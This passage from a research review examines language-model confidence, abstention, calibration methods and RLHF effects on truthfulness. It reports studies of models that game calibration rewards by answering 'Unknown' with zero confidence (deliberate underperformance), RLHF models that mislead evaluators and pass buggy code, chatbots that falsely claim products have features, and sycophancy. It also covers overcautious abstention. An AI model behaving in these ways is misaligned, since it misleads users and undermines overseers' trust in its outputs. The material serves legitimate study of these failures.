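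By contrast, the refusal direction that Du and colleagues took from the Llama base model had little effect in the final model. The two results are compatible because a direction for unknown names represents something about the question rather than a response to it, so it is also useful for predicting text.

The feature for unknown names also affects whether the model can recall a fact. Some attention heads carry information about a subject from its name to the position where the model answers, and they attend more to names the model knows. Adding the feature's direction to the model's activations reduced this attention even for known names. A steered model may therefore decline to answer partly because it can no longer retrieve the fact.

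Steering had less effect when the model was asked directly about what it knew. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown subject, Gemma leaned towards "Yes". Adding the direction for known or unknown names shifted its answers as expected, but only slightly.

### Declining by default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, declining to answer seems to be the default in a conversation. Researchers gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with pickleball. When they asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

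The researchers traced this behaviour with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next token. Features that respond to the conversational format activated a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question was about. Features for unfamiliar names activated this group further, and they also seem to be active by default when a name appears.

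For a question about Michael Jordan, features related to him activated known-answer features, which represent known subjects and answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. Weakening those features for the question about Jordan sometimes made the model give words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

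This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but does not know the fact asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer about him too. Familiarity with Karpathy's name therefore seems to have switched off the model's default of declining to answer, even though it could not reliably name one of his papers.

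The circuit is only a partial explanation. The interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers also compared two formats in one model, not a base model with its post-trained version. Base models see little text in the conversational format, so post-training probably created the link between that format and declining, but the researchers did not test this.

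Newer models may make fewer such errors. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by *Nature*, of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer ones almost never cited nonexistent sources. The analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed. It also may not cover the mistake about Karpathy, because the paper was real and only the author was wrong.

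### Using confidence to abstain

A model can also recognize a subject but be unsure which of several answers is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence in the possible answers when deciding whether to abstain. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten with four options.

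In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers rescaled the probability each model assigned to its chosen option to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, and called the result calibrated confidence. They also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to state its confidence using one of ten phrases.

The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining, and GPT-4o chose it for 56.6% of the questions. Its calibrated confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would abstain on. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

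However, GPT-4o did not use its confidence very effectively. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it answered when it could decline. Its calibrated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidences for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 94%.

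The instructions may have contributed to this. They warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The fifth option could therefore mean "none of these" as well as "I don't know", and Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models use "none of the above" poorly.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma. To do this, they compared its activations on two groups of 25 questions it had answered correctly, one where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and one where the preference was weak. On new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

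The steering shows that this direction affects whether Gemma abstains. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents Gemma's chance of being right, because the direction may partly encode a preference for abstaining. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measured that shift partly by the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma abstained whenever that option was the most probable.

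Going from the strongest high-confidence steering to the strongest low-confidence steering reduced Gemma's right answers by about 30 per 100 questions and its wrong answers by about 29. The extra abstentions therefore did little to filter out errors specifically.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even when the threshold was only about 46%.

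Gemma rarely abstained with the same prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. The phrasing of a request can therefore strongly affect whether a model with low confidence says "I don't know".

### Do models know when they are wrong?

Calibrated and stated confidence each helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the other. The two measures correlated only moderately, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. To see whether both came from the same internal information, Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. The best probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in calibrated confidence.

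These predictions were largely independent. The activations explained 27 percentage points of the variance in stated confidence that calibrated confidence did not, and 45 points of the variance in calibrated confidence that stated confidence did not. Gemma's activations therefore contained more information about its confidence than either measure alone.

They contained much less information about whether its answer was right. The best probe for correctness had an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for Gemma's calibrated confidence. After accounting for the two confidence measures, the researchers found no further correctness signal that helped predict abstention.

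So a model can represent its confidence and use it to decide whether to answer, without having a reliable signal that its answer is wrong. The claim that models "know when they are wrong" treats these two abilities as one. If a model is confident in a false answer, a mechanism that makes it abstain at low confidence will not stop it from giving that answer. Orgad and colleagues' probes were also poor at identifying questions to which a model kept giving the same wrong answer.

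The 0.59 figure comes from linear probes on one model and one set of difficult questions, so it is not a general limit. GPT-4o's output probabilities did much better on the same kind of question, but researchers outside OpenAI can't probe its activations.

Ferrando and colleagues found a stronger signal in the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Among questions the model did not decline, one feature's activation before the answer began separated those it would get right from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.732. The same feature was active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

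The abstention experiments included no base or reasoning models, so they can't show how post-training sets the threshold. The models abstained on between 27% and 82% of the questions in the second phase, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether RLHF or some other part of training explains the difference.

### Error and abstention rates in current models

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a factual benchmark that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

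hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + declined)

The benchmark's publisher, Artificial Analysis, tests commercial and openly available models. At the start of November 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as having the highest net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model. Readers can estimate the share of each kind of answer from the published figures.

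| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Declining more often would raise its net score only if it declined more questions it would get wrong than questions it would get right, so extra caution would not help unless the model could tell which questions it was likely to get wrong.

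A model with a low hallucination rate can also leave many questions unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. So it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, and declined or only partly answered about half or more.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54. Most of the 46 points it missed came from questions it declined or partly answered, and only about 9 came from wrong answers. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless says the score suggests that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts.

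Scores have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the benchmark first appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis was still 17%. The current version is not directly comparable with the original, but it dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

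A more accurate model can still make more false claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often. Anthropic also found a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

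## Which methods restore calibration after post-training?

Developers can correct a post-trained model's confidence without further training, by rescaling its probabilities or using the base model as a reference. They can also train the model further, by rewarding accurate confidence or providing examples of it. Rescaling takes the least compute, but it does not improve how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

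### Rescaling the output

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T, before the softmax:

p(answer) = exp(logit of that answer / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over all answers

In a choice between two answers, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/T. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become √19, or about 4.36, to 1, which is a probability of about 0.81. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

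Temperature scaling doesn't change AUROC in a two-way choice either. If a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.95 and its answer to another 0.90, setting T to 2 lowers them to 0.81 and 0.75. If the first answer is wrong and the second is right, no temperature will rank the second higher.

With more than two options per question, temperature scaling can change which of two answers has the higher confidence. Suppose the top answers to two four-option questions have probabilities of 0.64 and 0.60. In the first question, the other three options share the rest equally, while in the second, one other option has all of it. With T = 2, the two confidences become 0.43 and 0.55. But the same T applies to every question, so scaling adds no information about which answers are right.

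Temperature scaling can work well on the kind of question used to choose T. In their tests of BaseCal, Tan and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B from 0.173 to 0.023 on TriviaQA and from 0.453 to 0.046 on Natural Questions. But when they chose T on one dataset and used it on another, Llama's ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a T chosen for the second dataset. They attribute this to differences in accuracy between datasets. A temperature that lowers confidence enough for hard questions lowers it too much for easy ones.

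### Using the base model as a reference

BaseCal needs no labelled answers. Its simpler version measures confidence in the post-trained model's answer as the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. This requires running a second model for every answer.

The other version replaces that second run with a learned projection. It takes the post-trained model's final-layer activation, h, and estimates the activation that the base model would have had at the same position:

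estimated base activation = W h + b

W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of learned numbers. Tan and colleagues trained the projection by running both models on the same questions and answers and minimizing the squared difference between the estimated and actual base activations. The base model's output layer then turns the estimate into token probabilities. The post-trained model still generates its answers from its own activations, so the answers do not change.

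The table shows the average ECE for the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. WebQuestions and SQuAD are two more sets of factual questions.

| Dataset | Before | Temperature scaling | BaseCal, re-scoring | BaseCal, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.070 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.143 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.078 | 0.181 | 0.195 |
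| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.084 | 0.264 | 0.286 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.082 | 0.277 | 0.320 |

BaseCal did about as well as temperature scaling on TriviaQA and better on MMLU, without labels. On the other three datasets, it roughly halved the ECE but left it high, so the base models' average token probabilities were poorly calibrated there too. The projection also worked after each stage of OLMo 2's post-training, lowering the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.163 to 0.058 after SFT, from 0.196 to 0.027 after DPO, and from 0.212 to 0.031 after RLVR. It also worked better with larger models, reaching an ECE of 0.050 with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

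Re-scoring works, which shows that the base model can evaluate answers it did not write. But because re-scoring uses a saved copy of the base model, it does not show whether the post-trained model keeps this ability. The projection is better evidence on that question because it starts from the post-trained model's activations. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely destroy information about calibration, because a linear map can recover it.

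But a linear map can also shrink the activations, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. Part of the improvement may therefore come from rescaling to match the base model's overall confidence. This would also explain why the projection, unlike ordinary temperature scaling, worked about equally well on datasets it was not trained on, since it isn't fitted to the model's accuracy on any particular dataset.

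AUROC would help separate the two explanations, but the main results give only ECE, the Brier score and accuracy above various confidence thresholds. For Llama on TriviaQA, the Brier score was 0.172 with re-scoring and 0.170 with temperature scaling, and the ECE was similar. The base model therefore probably ranked these answers about as well as the post-trained model did. With the projection, answers above any threshold were more often right. This is weak evidence of better ranking, because lower confidences also leave fewer answers above each threshold.

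### Learning a temperature from the base model

An earlier method, DACA, uses the base model only to choose a temperature. It adjusts the temperature until the post-trained model's probabilities on unlabelled multiple-choice questions match the base model's. It uses only questions on which the two models choose the same option, because matching probabilities on the others could make the post-trained model underconfident. For example, the post-trained model may have learned that the answer is B, while the base model prefers C and gives B a probability of 0.2. Matching would then lower the post-trained model's confidence in the correct answer to 0.2.

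In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this to questions on which the models disagree. They converted each layer's activations into probabilities for the answer options and compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. When the two models agreed on the answer, their predictions were similar across the layers, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. When they disagreed, their predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

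Their method, Dual-Align, chooses T to minimize the average of

(1 − Δ) × KL(base ‖ post-trained) + Δ × (S_post − S_base)²

Δ is the largest jump from one layer to the next in the difference between the two models' predictions. The method mainly matches the models' final probabilities when Δ is small and their values of S when Δ is large. S measures how evenly the logit of the model's chosen answer is spread over the layers after the jump. Raising T makes this spread more even, so matching S pushes T up if S is lower in the post-trained model than in the base model. Once the method has chosen T, it no longer needs the base model.

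The table gives the ECE of three post-trained models on MMLU. The last column uses labelled answers.

| Model | Before | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align thus did nearly as well as temperature scaling with labels. Both parts of its objective contributed. For Llama, matching only the final probabilities gave an ECE of 0.103, and matching only S gave 0.061.

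Luo and colleagues' explanation for this success is less convincing. They interpret a low S as a sign that the model settles on an answer early and then keeps a rigid, uniform confidence through the later layers. Their formula implies the opposite, because equal logits at every layer would give the highest possible S. The method may still work because S happens to indicate how much to raise the temperature. It still produces only a single temperature, which has the same limits on discrimination as any other.

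### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual RLVR reward. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

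p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. With p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and about 0.24 if it states 0.95. Because p² grows with p, the average reward is also highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

If the reward for correctness is too small relative to the confidence penalty, a model can score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by answering honestly. With the penalty alone, an honest answer with a 0.6 chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would lose nothing. Doubling the penalty while keeping the reward for correctness still makes the wrong answer score better whenever the honest answer's chance of being right is below 0.5. With log loss as the penalty, that threshold is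 about 0.65.

Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) that models learn to exploit such rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They removed two passages at random from each question, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with different rewards.

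| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The relative loss of accuracy was greatest on hard questions, where deliberate failure is most advantageous. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On difficult mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, perhaps because the model learned to give up before it learned to solve the problems. With the RLCR reward, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the accuracy from correctness-only training on all four datasets.

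### How well the reward works

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on either 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions or 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each model on similar questions and on five or six datasets of other kinds. The AUROC and ECE figures refer to stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
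|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| None, tested on mathematics | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

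RLCR was almost as accurate as RLVR on familiar tasks, and it improved both discrimination and calibration. On new tasks it roughly halved the ECE, but only to 0.21 or 0.25, which is still large. The models also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Part of the improvement may come from teaching the model to state information it already had. After RLVR on HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying right answers, but its answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. On new tasks, however, RLCR's stated confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the RLVR model's answer probabilities.

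The written analysis of uncertainty improved calibration much less than the reward did. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but it used less than half the tokens.

Damani and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning on mathematics. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE on new tasks to 0.18. But accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%, possibly because fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned.

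### Other calibration rewards

RLCR has difficulty correcting a model that always states the same confidence. GRPO learns by comparing sampled responses, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that it therefore learns only from the confidence values the model writes. If every sampled response states 95%, comparing them cannot show that 60% would have received a higher reward.

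One solution is to measure a model's confidence instead of having the model state it in text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) calculates confidence with a readout that training can adjust directly, using the gradient of the calibration error. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead calibrates the agreement between sampled answers. It rewards a model when its correct answers agree in meaning and its incorrect answers differ, so that agreement becomes a better sign of correctness.

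Other methods change the target for stated confidence. RLCR compares stated confidence with the outcome of a single attempt, which is 1 or 0. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) samples several responses to each question and compares stated confidence with the share that are correct. It penalizes the absolute difference between the two. This penalty would encourage overconfidence if the target were a single outcome, but when the target is a success rate of 0.6, the penalty is smallest at a stated confidence of 0.6.

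*CALIBER* uses the success rate as the target for the confidence that the model states before reasoning, and the outcome of the single attempt as the target for the confidence it states after answering. The paper tests this on two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems, and reruns simplified versions of earlier methods under the same conditions. The table gives results for the confidence stated after the answer.

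| Model and reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 78.9% | 0.502 | 0.211 | 0.317 |
| 7B, RLCR | 78.6% | 0.753 | 0.092 | 0.161 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.806 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| 30B, correctness only | 83.3% | 0.528 | 0.162 | 0.418 |
| 30B, RLCR | 82.6% | 0.807 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.797 | 0.022 | 0.111 |

The rerun confirms that RLCR also works on models other than Qwen. CALIBER was clearly better than RLCR for the smaller model, but on mathematics the larger model did about equally well with both methods. The researchers used ECE and AUROC on the same mathematics problems as in the table to choose which version of each model to report, so the TriviaQA results are a fairer test. On SimpleQA, where the models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, CALIBER's ECE was still 0.296 for the smaller model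 and 0.399 for the larger one.

The targets do seem to matter for new tasks. When the researchers swapped them, the smaller model's ECE on mathematics fell slightly, from 0.028 to 0.024, but it rose from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA.

The experiment also shows that low ECE does not guarantee useful confidence. With a method that elicited confidence only before the answer, the larger model had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost as low as with CALIBER. But its AUROC was 0.508, barely above chance, so the model had learned little more than its average accuracy.

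### Teaching confidence from repeated attempts

Another method is to fine-tune the model on examples of the confidence it should state, instead of rewarding accurate confidence. Cacioli tried this with the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was almost always near the maximum. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then used SFT to train Gemma to give its most common answer with that confidence. Cacioli calls the target "self-consistency", but computing it requires an answer key because it depends on how many answers were correct, not just how many agreed.

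Cacioli registered the method and the criteria for success in advance. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common sampled answer was right. The result was negative, with AUROC on new TriviaQA questions falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered plan was to stop at this point.

Cacioli traced the failure to the filter, which had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples from the training data, so the model could do well in training by writing 95% every time. In a follow-up outside the registered plan, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 for a measure based on the probabilities of the answer's first token. When Cacioli shuffled the target confidences between questions, AUROC was only 0.501, so practice with the format alone did not explain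 the improvement.

Because this success was post hoc, it needs to be repeated. It also has several limitations:

- **Only two confidence levels.** Gemma wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right 22.3% of the time at the lower level and 77.1% at the higher one, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Replacing the two numbers with 22% and 77% would remove nearly all of this error without changing the AUROC.
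- **Lower accuracy.** Accuracy on TriviaQA again fell by about 7.5 percentage points. Since the filtered training had the same effect, examples with wrong answers are probably not the main cause.
- **Uncertain transfer.** On MMLU, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy apparently jumped from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the format of the answers had also changed, and the control model's answers were mostly unreadable to the scoring program.

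### Choosing a method

No experiment has compared all these methods on the same model and questions, so the table lists what each method requires and the kind of improvement it has shown, rather than exact ECE values.

| Method | Data | Access | New kinds of question | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled answers | Output probabilities | Often needs a new temperature | Little or no change |
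| BaseCal, re-scoring | None | Output probabilities of the base model | Nothing to refit, but ECE varies widely | About the same on TriviaQA |
| BaseCal, projection | Unlabelled questions | Activations of both models | Worked about equally well | Unclear |
| Dual-Align | Unlabelled multiple-choice questions | Activations of both models to choose T | Unclear | Little or no change |
| Calibration rewards | Questions with checkable answers | Weights | Lower ECE, but often still high | Improved |
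| SFT on success rates | Labelled answers and repeated samples | Weights | Small improvement on MMLU | Improved, but only post hoc |

If the only problem is that a model's confidences are too high, few methods do better than temperature scaling with a modest set of labelled answers. The base model is a useful substitute for the labels if the developer has published it. Neither approach is enough if the model gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, as RLVR models often do when stating their confidence.

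Further training can restore calibration. The evidence is strongest for calibration rewards, because two research groups found similar benefits in different model families. Xie and colleagues also improved both measures by applying supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. Steering the components behind overconfidence mostly lowered confidence for all answers.

Training a separate model to judge answers can be a good alternative to retraining the original. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5 7B to judge whether the RLVR model's answers were right. On mathematics, this second model ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.67, and had the same ECE of 0.10. RLCR was better on new tasks, though only slightly after training on mathematics, and it does not require running a second large model.

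Someone who can see only a model's text can't use most of these methods, but can still check its answers and replace each stated confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were right. This would work well for the fine-tuned Gemma, whose two confidence levels separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but would help little with the original Gemma, which stated near-maximum confidence for almost everything.

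## Does training on human approval teach models to say what they do not represent as true?

Training on human approval can teach a model to make claims that contradict information in its own prompt. It is harder to show that the model still represents those claims as false when it makes them.

A false answer can have several causes. The model may lack the information, as when it invents a birthday for an obscure person. It may have the information but not use it, as when the Apertus base model represented the truth of negated statements but still called nearly all of them false. Training may also have rewarded a claim that conflicts with the information the model has. For example, a sales chatbot might learn to say that a product has a feature, even though the chatbot's data lists that feature as missing, because customers rate that reply more highly.

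To establish that rewards caused a false answer, researchers need to show that the model can give the right answer in other circumstances and that the reward favoured the false one. Evidence that reward models prefer confident wording is not enough, because a confident answer can be true.

### Convincing human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones after RLHF. In one task, a version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task, computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to judge a program from a 7-billion-parameter coding model.

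For the questions, the rewards came from a reward model trained either on judgments of such arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The coding model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled the checks students wrote themselves. The table shows results before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
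|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

The models had become more persuasive, but they may not have represented their answers as wrong. If training favours arguments that people accept, persuasive arguments for wrong answers become more common whether or not the model represents those answers as wrong. For example, a buggy program that passes two simple tests gets the full reward even if nothing in the model represents the bug. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, which detected wrong outputs little better than chance. But they had trained it on the answers "yes"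 and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", so its failure is weak evidence that the activations lacked information about which outputs were wrong.

Rewarding correctness itself made the model more accurate, and it misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also attributes the misleading behaviour to a reward that favours what persuades people. No replication with newer models seems to have appeared.

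### Comparing claims with estimated beliefs

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also tried to estimate what the models believed. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for the truth. The researchers compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

Each model played a shop's chatbot, and a customer asked for a product with a particular feature. The prompt stated that the cheapest product had the feature, stated that it did not, or left this unspecified. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

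| Product data | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. In one example, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button. Before RLHF, the chatbot named the two ovens that had the button and said the data were unclear for the third. After RLHF, it said all three had the button.

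To estimate belief, Liang and colleagues asked the same model directly whether the product had the feature, and took the probability of the option for "yes" as the belief, p. Another language model read the chatbot's reply and classified its claim, y, which is 1 if the chatbot claimed the feature was there and 0 if it claimed the opposite. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose a model gives half of all statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. If it asserts only the likely ones, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts half of the unlikely ones, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. A model that asserted exactly the statements it considered unlikely would have a correlation of −1 and again an index of 0. The index therefore measures indifference to the truth,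 and a consistent liar is not indifferent.

After RLHF, the index was 0.285 higher (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. Their evidence is a plot in which the trained models made positive claims much more often, especially where the estimated belief was low. They give no number for the change in the estimated beliefs.

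The belief measure is not independent of the claims, because both come from the same model after the same training. RLHF can also change the probabilities of short answers, as it did for GPT-4. If it made the chatbot more likely to choose "yes" when asked directly, the estimated beliefs would move with the claims, and the index could miss part of the change. The direct question also allows only "yes" or "no", so it has no clear right answer when the data leave the feature unspecified. For GPT-4o-mini on another test, the paper reports a correlation of −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52, but it lists the index as 0.952.

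The product data are firmer evidence because they do not depend on any estimate of belief. Even when the prompt included the fact that the feature was missing, the trained Llama 3 8B claimed it was there about two thirds of the time. Together with the answers to the direct questions, this suggests that RLHF taught the chatbot to make claims it would often deny in a different context. Liang and colleagues did not use a probe or an intervention, one of which would be needed to test whether the chatbot's activations still represented those claims as false during the sales conversation.

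### Agreeing with the user

Researchers have looked inside models more often when studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which, after an April 2025 update, praised a user who felt like both a "god" and a "prophet".

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links sycophancy to preference data that lead the reward to favour agreement. The formula for RLHF with a KL penalty shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 10% of the time before training, agreement earns 1 more unit of reward, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5. The model that maximises reward minus the penalty would agree 45% of the time. The calculation does not require any change in how the model represents the claim.

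A test of whether the representation changes must exclude facts that the model never learned. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore analyses only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) applies a similar filter.

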